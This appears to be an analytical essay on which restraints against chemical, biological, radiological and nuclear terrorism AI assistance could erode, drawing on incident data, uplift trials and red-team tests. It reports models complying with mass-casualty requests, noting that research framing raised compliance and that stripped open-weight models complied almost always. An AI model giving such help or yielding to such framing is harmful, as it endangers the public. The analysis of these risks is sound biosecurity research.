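# Which terrorist restraints AI assistance would and would not erode

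## The explanations for restraint and how to test them against AI

CBRN terrorism is the use or attempted use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by people who are not acting for a state. In principle, some of these weapons could kill far more people than any bomb a terrorist group has built, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have both shown interest in them. Yet mass killing by these means has hardly happened. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, found no unequivocal case of a non-state attacker causing harm on the scale implied by "weapon of mass destruction", which they take to exceed the effects of all but the largest conventional attacks. In the closest cases, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, there is doubt about either the attackers' intentions or the number of victims.

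A mass-casualty attack here means one intended to kill hundreds of people or more. A restraint is anything that has kept a violent group or person from attempting one, whether inability, fear or unwillingness. Scholars have proposed several restraints, and for a long time it mattered little which of them prevented the most attacks, since the result was the same. It matters more now that AI systems can advise, teach, troubleshoot and plan. Their help could make a large difference to a group that lacks knowledge, and perhaps none to a group that fears angering its own supporters.

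### How rare the attempts have been

The fullest public record is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from open sources. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, counts 581 attempts in the database to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among attempts involving biological agents, 26 of 130 (20%) succeeded.

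*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), the consortium's own summary, lists 593 events for 1990 to 2024 (the small difference from Righetti's total probably reflects a different version of the data). Only 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The others include plots that the plotters dropped or the police broke up. Twenty-eight of the 284 involved a biological agent, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. At least 122 of the 284 took place during an active insurgency, a setting that Binder thinks researchers have wrongly lumped together with terrorism. The known toll over 35 years is 546 dead and at least 5,845 injured, or about 16 deaths a year worldwide for all four kinds of weapon. The true toll is probably higher, because the public record gives no casualty figures for some attacks.

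The record also misses plots that never became public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Most of the record predates capable AI. The *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* page lists its last update as 31 December 2024, so few of the plotters in it could have consulted a strong model.

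For biological weapons, Carus (1998) made an older and more careful count in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a working paper he revised until 2001. He looked for every known case of illicit biological agent use, possession, threat or interest in the twentieth century. He found 54 cases with an alleged terrorist behind them, and more than minimal evidence for 27. Thirteen of the 27 were threats or hoaxes, which leaves 14 in which terrorists took a real interest, the number Righetti uses. They acquired an agent in eight of the 14, used it or tried to in five, and verifiably made people ill in one. In that case, in 1984, the Rajneeshees, a religious sect in Oregon, gave an estimated 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died.

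Eight out of 14 is 57%, higher than the 45% for CBRN weapons generally, but the 57% only measures acquisition. Ackerman and Jacome distinguish a harmful agent from a weapon, which also needs a means of delivery, and delivery is often the harder part for non-state attackers. Righetti thinks 57% overestimates how often a lone attacker would get past the practical obstacles, partly because failures leave fewer traces than successes.

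### Could not, or would not

Technical difficulty is the most common explanation. In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin write that the difficulty of making and deploying chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely explains why they are rare. A related explanation is the need for experts. Binder finds that the people in his data generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and a group that wants such skills has to recruit, pay and trust someone who has them.

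Fear of failure is a matter of judgement more than skill. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative. In their account, guns and bombs already work, while a new weapon that fails embarrasses the group and wastes its resources.

The remaining explanations concern the consequences of an attack or the attacker's goals. Many groups depend on a constituency that gives them approval, money, shelter or recruits, and they might lose that support if they committed an atrocity. They may also fear retaliation by the state they attack. Ackerman and Jacome count the likely response among the reasons radiological attacks are uncommon, although they also say that terrorists generally do not subscribe to traditional notions of deterrence. The last explanation is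 ideology. Righetti concludes from the literature that most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible. They may want attention for a cause, and an infectious disease could kill the people they claim to fight for.

Some of these explanations attribute restraint to inability and others to unwillingness, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which applies. Suppose a group that has fought its government with bombs for years considers using poison gas, drops the idea, and later bombs a barracks. Its members may have known no chemistry, or they may have had a competent chemist but feared that the farmers who hide and feed them would turn them out. A researcher working from newspapers and court files would record both cases the same way, as an abandoned chemical plot followed by a conventional attack. If the group had a patient and well-informed AI adviser, it might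 go ahead with the gas in the first case but would still bomb the barracks in the second.

Binder's data include real cases like this. He knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. The count alone does not explain why, and he calls for more research into how attackers choose their weapons.

Some cases directly support the "could not" explanation. Carus found abundant evidence that some people wanted to inflict mass casualties with biological agents, and judged that they lacked the capability to carry out their plans. They included R.I.S.E., a small American group whose two founders intended to kill most of the human race so that mankind could start again. Such cases show that inability sometimes prevented attacks, but they cannot show that it stopped the far larger number of violent groups that never looked at these weapons.

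People use "would not" for two different kinds of restraint. A capability restraint makes success unlikely, slow or costly. A motive restraint would hold even if success were certain, because the attacker does not want the result or its consequences. Fear of failure is therefore a capability restraint, although it looks like unwillingness from the outside. A group that rejects a weapon only because it might not work would no longer object if the weapon worked.

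| Explanation | Quantity it works through | Would it hold if success were certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance of success; cost | No |
| Need for experts | Number of people needed; cost | No |
| Fear of failure | Chance of success; cost of a failed attempt | No |
| Dependence on supporters | Reaction of others | Yes |
| Fear of retaliation | Reaction of others | Yes |
| Ideology | The attacker's aims | Yes |

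Much of the disagreement about AI and terrorism is about how much weight the lower half of this table deserves. In the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen reviews two decades of crude and mostly ineffective chemical plots, attributes the poor results to high barriers to entry, and concludes that AI and synthetic biology will likely let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. Glazzard and colleagues share his account of the past but are much more sceptical about AI, because they think attackers will still need a great deal of skill and knowledge. Both treat difficulty as the main restraint. If much of the restraint came from supporters, retaliation and ideology, then even a large fall in difficulty would produce fewer attacks than Bergen's argument suggests.

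### The test

A restraint may work through an attack's chance of success, its cost, the number of people it needs, the reaction of others, or the attacker's aims. The test is whether AI assistance changes that factor directly, indirectly, or not at all.

AI affects a restraint directly when its assistance itself changes the quantity the restraint depends on. If a model answers questions that a group would otherwise have needed a trained chemist to answer, the group needs fewer people. AI does not affect a restraint when that quantity does not depend on anything a model supplies. For example, villagers who would be disgusted by a mass poisoning would be just as disgusted if the poison had been easier to make.

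Indirect effects, in which AI changes one quantity and people respond to the change, are easier to overlook. The most important is a motive response, a rise in the attempt rate (the number of people or groups per year who seriously try) because success has become more likely. Righetti's example is that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to bother than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Ackerman and Jacome describe another indirect route, through imitation. One successful attack, even a lucky one, would show others that a non-state attacker can do it.

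If *a* is the number of attempts per year and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks per year is *a* × *p*. Help that doubles *p* alone doubles that expected number. If *a* also doubles in response, the expected number quadruples, so the effect on the attempt rate needs separate treatment.

Righetti's own model is a longer version of the same product. It concerns one scenario, a lone actor or a group of up to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six factors:

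- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share who would also get past practical obstacles and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

He links AI capabilities directly to the laboratory, practical and epidemic factors. He lists no direct effect on the share of people who would try, noting only that AI might make bioterrorism more salient. But in his estimates for a future where AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, he raises that share too. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, laboratory success rises from about 1% to about 11%, and the yearly rate of trying doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Together these changes multiply the estimate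 for that group by about 22, compared with about 11 if the rate of trying stayed the same. The numbers are one researcher's judgements, and the rate of trying is among the least certain of them. In his survey of biosecurity specialists and practised forecasters, estimates of that rate spanned several orders of magnitude.

### Uplift, and which model gives the help

Evidence that terrorists use AI does not by itself show that AI makes them more dangerous. Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI assistance over what the same person can achieve with other tools, such as internet search. Byman and Subrahmanian cite an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 which reportedly says that the main accused in a Delhi bombing used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. ChatGPT gave him uplift only if he got further than he would have with the videos alone, and the charge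 sheet cannot show whether he did. Bergen cites interviews in which 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but the interviews also cannot show how much the members would have achieved without AI. None of that work involved CBRN weapons.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't, so Righetti defines his laboratory threshold by a randomised trial. To meet it, access to AI would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a demanding virology task by ten percentage points. Because the trial would measure success in a working laboratory with no police to avoid, his model keeps the practical obstacles as a separate factor.

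How much uplift an attacker gets also depends on how capable the model is and whether its safeguards work. Working safeguards block help with mass-casualty weapons even when the user disguises the purpose. If the developer never built safeguards in, or the user has got round them, the attacker can get whatever help the model is capable of giving. On 26 May 2026, according to CSIS, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download. The strength of the best ones matters more than the number, and Byman and Subrahmanian judge that the most recent are probably not far behind those of the large AI companies.

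Safeguards may also fail where a developer has installed them. Bergen reports on a test of 27 models, published in July 2026 by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. Fifteen models gave information about these weapons that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave real assistance with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. The test examined what the models wrote, but did not measure uplift, which depends on what a person could have done with the answers.

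Righetti labels his estimates "pre-mitigation", meaning that they describe the risk if AI reaches a given level of ability and nobody adds further protection. The three-way test similarly covers what AI assistance would do to a restraint if an attacker could get it, without estimating how often a model would refuse. Safeguards can reduce any direct effect the test finds, and any motive response that follows from it, but they make no difference where AI doesn't affect the restraint.

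## Technical difficulty

Technical difficulty is the restraint that AI assistance most obviously threatens. A mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon requires written knowledge, tacit knowledge, materials and equipment, and a means of delivery, and AI can supply some of these much better than others.

Written knowledge is what a person could learn by reading. Language models supply it well because they are trained on a great deal of scientific text and can select, combine and explain it at the reader's level. Much of this knowledge was already online, but a novice had to know what to look for. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio contrasts someone who types a question and gets a single combined answer with someone who searches for the pieces and probably fails to find them.

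Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into writing, such as judging by eye whether cells in a dish are healthy. A model can describe healthy cells, and recent models can suggest from a photograph what went wrong. The person still has to do the work by hand, and researchers disagree sharply about how far such advice can replace practice.

A model can't supply physical materials or equipment. It can explain what a laboratory needs and help its user waste less, but somebody still has to pay, find the space and deal with suppliers who may ask questions.

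Delivery means getting the agent to its victims in a form that harms them. Ackerman and Jacome think this is often harder than obtaining the agent. AI can help with the planning, but the engineering and testing depend on practical skill, as laboratory work does, and a group in hiding has few chances to practice.

### Chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria

Two jihadist groups had much of what an AI system cannot provide, and still built only crude chemical weapons. Bergen recounts that from late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs meant to spread lethal amounts of chlorine. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that all the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine. American forces killed or captured many of those responsible.

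The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, had far more resources. It had some 30,000 fighters, drew about 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas for bombs and rockets, but at low concentrations compared with the gas used in the First World War. Bergen judges the whole effort not much more sophisticated than al-Qaeda in Iraq's.

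Written knowledge was probably not the main shortage, since armies had used both chemicals a century earlier. Bergen describes weaknesses in production quality and delivery, which depend on practical skill, suitable equipment and undisturbed time. A good AI adviser might have helped with the skill, but it could not have provided an industrial plant or kept American forces away from the people doing the work. Nobody can tell from this history which shortage mattered most, or therefore how much better the Islamic State would have done with AI. But a small cell with the same adviser would have almost none of the Islamic State's other advantages, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that AI alone would put such weapons within its reach.

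### What people can plan with AI

Early research on uplift looked only at plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Each of the 36 participants could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Expert graders found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The models sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge. Both models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

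Later planning trials showed larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials since 2023. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 30 experts and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A later controlled trial produced uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial in 2025, by contrast, produced no evidence of uplift.

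RAND also published a much more pessimistic paper in December 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have underestimated the danger. An earlier version, from June 2025, gives two reasons: assessors wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and they rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that miss some of the ways AI can help.

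Brent and McKelvey challenge the assumption about tacit knowledge by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put each item into words. They questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus, and judged the guidance accurate.

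The Norwegian case shows that a determined man without a teacher can sometimes do difficult chemistry. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, it involved an explosive, and people who tried something similar and gave up would leave little trace. The dialogues are also limited evidence, because the people asking the questions could recognise a good answer and knew what to ask next, which a novice might not be able to do, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether the instructions were enough.

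### The laboratory trials

The best evidence on that point comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, without anyone teaching them how. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core series modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

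Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though the difference was just short of significance (P = 0.059), and it succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%).

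So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all, and it probably did not triple the chance of success. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

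The trial did not require participants to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. They worked in a fully equipped one, although they had to pick the right supplies from a long inventory. Completion rates were low even though participants were spared this one of the four parts of the difficulty.

Earlier laboratory evidence was more limited. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes a 2025 pilot with five people in each group. Its results tended to favour AI, but the pilot was too small to establish anything.

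*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, came out in the same month as the study by Hong and colleagues but reported very different results for work done entirely on a computer. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they beat experts who had the internet but no AI. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

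The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has results of both kinds. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with an internet-only group (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate itself rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would put the AI group at about 54%, which is still a large effect. On troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 44%.

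AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This seems to contradict the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The trial deserves more weight, because AISI gives no sample size or success rates for its work, and because more persistent people may both consult a model more and do better anyway.

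The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a later trial, from November 2026, that returned to planning. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous historical virus, using either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but its data can't support so firm a conclusion. The sample was small, one participant's result was an extreme outlier, and no group used internet search alone, so the trial compared the two models but did not measure uplift over other tools. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

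### From the screen to the bench

Almost everyone now accepts that AI greatly improves what novices can do at a computer, but people disagree about whether that improvement carries over to physical work.

Sceptics have good evidence that much of the technical difficulty would remain even with AI assistance. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), the evaluation group where Righetti, a senior author of the trial, now works. On that benchmark, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%. Yet novices who could consult o3 for eight weeks finished the core sequence no more often than those who could not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast and suggests that AI may help much more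 with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and an expert can often tell when an answer is wrong, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may follow bad advice for days. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped.

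The replies to the sceptics question how much of this gap is really tacit knowledge. One uses the trial's own data. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn from a mentor how to use sterile technique and assess cells by eye. But 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones.

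In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a follow-up for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so more than a lack of practical skill held the novices back. They still think tacit knowledge matters a great deal, and compare a written protocol to a recipe book, which can't turn its reader into a great chef.

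Götting questions the category of tacit knowledge. He suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold them, which would explain how it answers questions that experts wrote to test hands-on knowledge. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also expect models to substitute for some knowledge that once took people decades to acquire, and they regard this lowering of barriers as the most immediate risk of misuse.

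Another reply is that an attacker may not need much skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection. The paper is written on behalf of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. If this is right, the trial's low completion rate overstates the barrier for someone who chooses an easier project. That would not show that AI has lowered the barrier, since many people could already carry out a project that needs only basic skills.

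If Brent and McKelvey are right that tacit knowledge was never much of an obstacle, then either most of the technical difficulty lay in finding and assembling written knowledge, or difficulty explains less of the rarity of attacks than most scholars think. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer notes, and hardly any recipients have used their training in an attack. For people with that training, at least, much of the restraint must come from something other than a lack of knowledge.

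Most of these replies come from people at or working with SecureBio, so they are not independent. The finding about bad advice is the most useful because it leads to a prediction. If novices failed partly because the models were wrong, better models should raise their success rate, but better advice would help much less if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill. The trial gives some support to both explanations. Wrong advice clearly hurt people assembling DNA, but it explains the virus production results less fully, since the AI group did slightly worse there even on the intermediate milestone.

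### Whether results from 2025 still hold

Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for newer models. The models in their trial are several generations old, and the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to those models and those users.

Advice has improved since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that accuracy rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a 2026 model recommends the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one got both wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents must interpret raw experimental data, including the failed and ambiguous results that published figures tend to leave out. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, along with areas where models still fall short.

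These results again come from on-screen tests, and the Active Site trial shows why we shouldn't read too much into them. But they are more relevant than another high quiz score because they concern the errors that held participants back in 2025. People who have used AI every day for another year may also get more out of it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work.

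Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Until somebody does, the 1.4-fold estimate is best treated as a rough floor for what a novice could now gain. The true figure could be several times higher, or it could still be close to 1.4 if manual skill is the real limit. Forecasters greatly overestimated completion rates in the first trial. They expected 12% without AI, nearly twice the actual rate, and 27% with it, about five times the actual rate.

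Automation could eventually make hands-on skill less of a barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments, so the person making the request needs less practical skill. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its reagents, restocked it and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. A group that owned such a laboratory would need less tacit knowledge but much more equipment, while a group using someone else's would have to get its request past the owners.

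### The AI-designed viruses of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, the journal *Science* published a study in which AI designed working viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a genome language model, which learns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, to generate hundreds of candidate genomes. When they built and tested the designs, 16 infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, Common Dreams reported. The team had first announced the work in September 2025.

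The viruses in the study are more than 90% similar to existing ones that infect bacteria, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, and they pose no danger to people. Bergen therefore overstates the result in taking it to show that AI can make entirely new viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, uses the viruses to argue for building several layers of defence now, before anyone demonstrates that AI can help produce a biological weapon.

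The Stanford and Arc viruses matter less to the restraint that has held terrorists back so far than the coverage suggested. Designing a new virus takes knowledge, but terrorists have rarely, if ever, got far enough to need it. The Stanford and Arc teams also had skilled people to build and test their designs. AI-enabled biology still involves a huge amount of manual laboratory work, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). Design could matter more for a capable attacker because it could raise the possible damage. Righetti's risk model accordingly treats the discovery of new viruses as a separate AI capability from laboratory coaching.

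Specialised design tools have also required expertise to use, a barrier that general-purpose AI may lower. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents for RAND and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. Some developers limit misuse by withholding details of how their tools work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can reconstruct a tool from the limited information its makers publish. Withholding details offers less protection the more often agents can do this.

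### What models will hand over

Uplift trials often switch safeguards off to see what a model could do. Tech Against Terrorism instead tested whether models would help someone who asked. Its director, Adam Hadley, reports the results in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel (*Guardrails Under Test*). His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up.

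The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then answered anyway. Around a third of the responses gave an attacker practical help that a web search would not have supplied (Bergen's summary wrongly says a third of the models). To check this, the team had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and compared its findings with each answer. Of the 15 models that went beyond the public material at least once, nine gave technically accurate, usable instructions.

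That is a better baseline than most tests of refusals have, and it partly answers the objection that everything is on the internet anyway. Hadley adds that an attacker may gain more from continued encouragement and many small corrections than from any one disclosure. But he groups explosives with CBRN weapons in these counts, and his example of usable instructions is about explosives, so the results can't show how many models would help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The laboratory trial also suggests that even an excellent text may do little for a novice.

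The results are most informative about safeguards. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of technically identical requests that gave research as the reason. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) adds that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how it behaved, and the two that did best were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. But two open-weight models whose safeguards outsiders had removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

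In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported on a newer run with more than 130 models, of which three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject.

AISI's experience was more encouraging on biology. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the expert time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Stronger safeguards protect only the models that have them, and AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading systems therefore mostly delay misuse. Within about a year, a determined person can probably get similar help from a model with no working safeguards.

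### How much of the difficulty erodes

AI assistance has already removed most of the barrier of written knowledge for anyone with a capable model that will answer their questions. The planning results are large and consistent, and they have grown stronger with each new generation of models. The barrier of tacit knowledge is eroding too, but more slowly, and nobody has measured how much current models erode it. The 2025 trial suggests a modest gain, and a larger one is likely now because the models' advice has since been corrected.

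Materials and equipment remain almost as hard to get as before. Delivery is an intermediate case. The models in Tech Against Terrorism's test complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning by AI agents, so they will help with the organisational side. But the uplift trials cover the planning and production of viruses, so they provide almost no evidence on whether AI would have solved the delivery problems that defeated al-Qaeda in Iraq.

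AI therefore helps most where someone already has the other parts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could check for it only in the cell-growing task, and everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. An organisation with money, premises and a few science graduates would plausibly gain more from AI than a lone novice.

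Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not produce an equally large increase in successful attacks. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold AI-driven increase in success in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

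## The need for expert recruits and a working organisation

Hardly anyone has all the skills that a CBRN weapon requires. A group that wants one has usually had to find specialists, persuade them to help with mass murder, trust them not to talk, and get them to work together for months or years. A biological programme alone draws on microbiology, chemistry, statistics, and mechanical and electrical engineering. Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich, who make this point in a War on the Rocks article of 20 November 2026, think one person is unlikely to know all of these. (Vladimir Ovchinsky presents their article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026), "AI and Bioterrorism".)

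Recruiting one specialist is not enough. Marshall and Juelich write that al-Qaeda hoped this would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start a biological programme. It found a microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, but he complained that he lacked resources, staff and time. He was also unwilling to do any laboratory work himself, so al-Qaeda still needed somebody to carry out his ideas.

Every recruit might also give the plot away. A member may confide in his brother, lose his nerve or quarrel with the leader. The police may also arrest him over something unrelated and find his phone. CSIS lists exposed networks among the consequences of operational mistakes.

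The risk of exposure can grow quickly as a group adds members. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plot before the attack. With *n* members, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten people, 19% for two and 10% for one.

Members of a real group differ in how likely they are to expose it, their risks are not independent, and some groups are much better than others at keeping secrets. If each member had an independent 2% chance of exposing the group, a group of ten would have only an 18% chance of exposure, slightly less than a group of two whose members each had a 10% chance. The risk also depends on how many members know what the work is for. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive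 research, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A terrorist group would find it much harder than a state to provide a cover story, salaries and real institutes, so more of its workers would probably have to know the purpose.

Being small helps only if the team can still do the work. In the example, two people have an 81% chance of staying secret and ten have about 35%. The two are at least as likely to succeed overall if their chance of technical success is at least 43% of the ten's (0.35 divided by 0.81). For a CBRN weapon, two people without help would probably fall well short of that. AI assistance could close some of that gap by doing work that the other eight used to do.

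### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a non-state group with the people and money for such a programme. Bergen writes that the apocalyptic Japanese cult had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it recruited some of the country's best students and scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, was willing to kill on a large scale.

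Much of what is known about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study that took several years and drew on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig is a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his co-authors were an adviser to the US Army on insider threats and a research scientist. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, most earlier analysts had concentrated on the cult's successful chemical attacks or its strangeness, and had paid much less attention to its failed biological programme.

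Asahara put Seiichi Endo in charge of the biological programme because of his education. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and had begun, but not finished, graduate work in virology. The cult mostly worked on bacteria and their toxins, so even its chief biologist had no deep knowledge of the organisms he was supposed to weaponise. He struggled to obtain or modify a dangerous strain of anthrax. He also delegated important tasks to members with no biological training.

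The cult did no better at delivery. It considered buying a commercial spraying system, but that would have taken about two months to arrive, and Asahara ordered his followers to build one themselves, though they lacked the engineering skills. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, remembered that the machine kept breaking down and that during attempted attacks it spouted like a whale.

The chemical programme did produce a lethal weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which members released on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). Bergen considers 13 deaths a small number for a nerve agent in a crowded, enclosed space, and takes the attack as evidence that even a rich group with real scientists could not build a true weapon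 of mass destruction.

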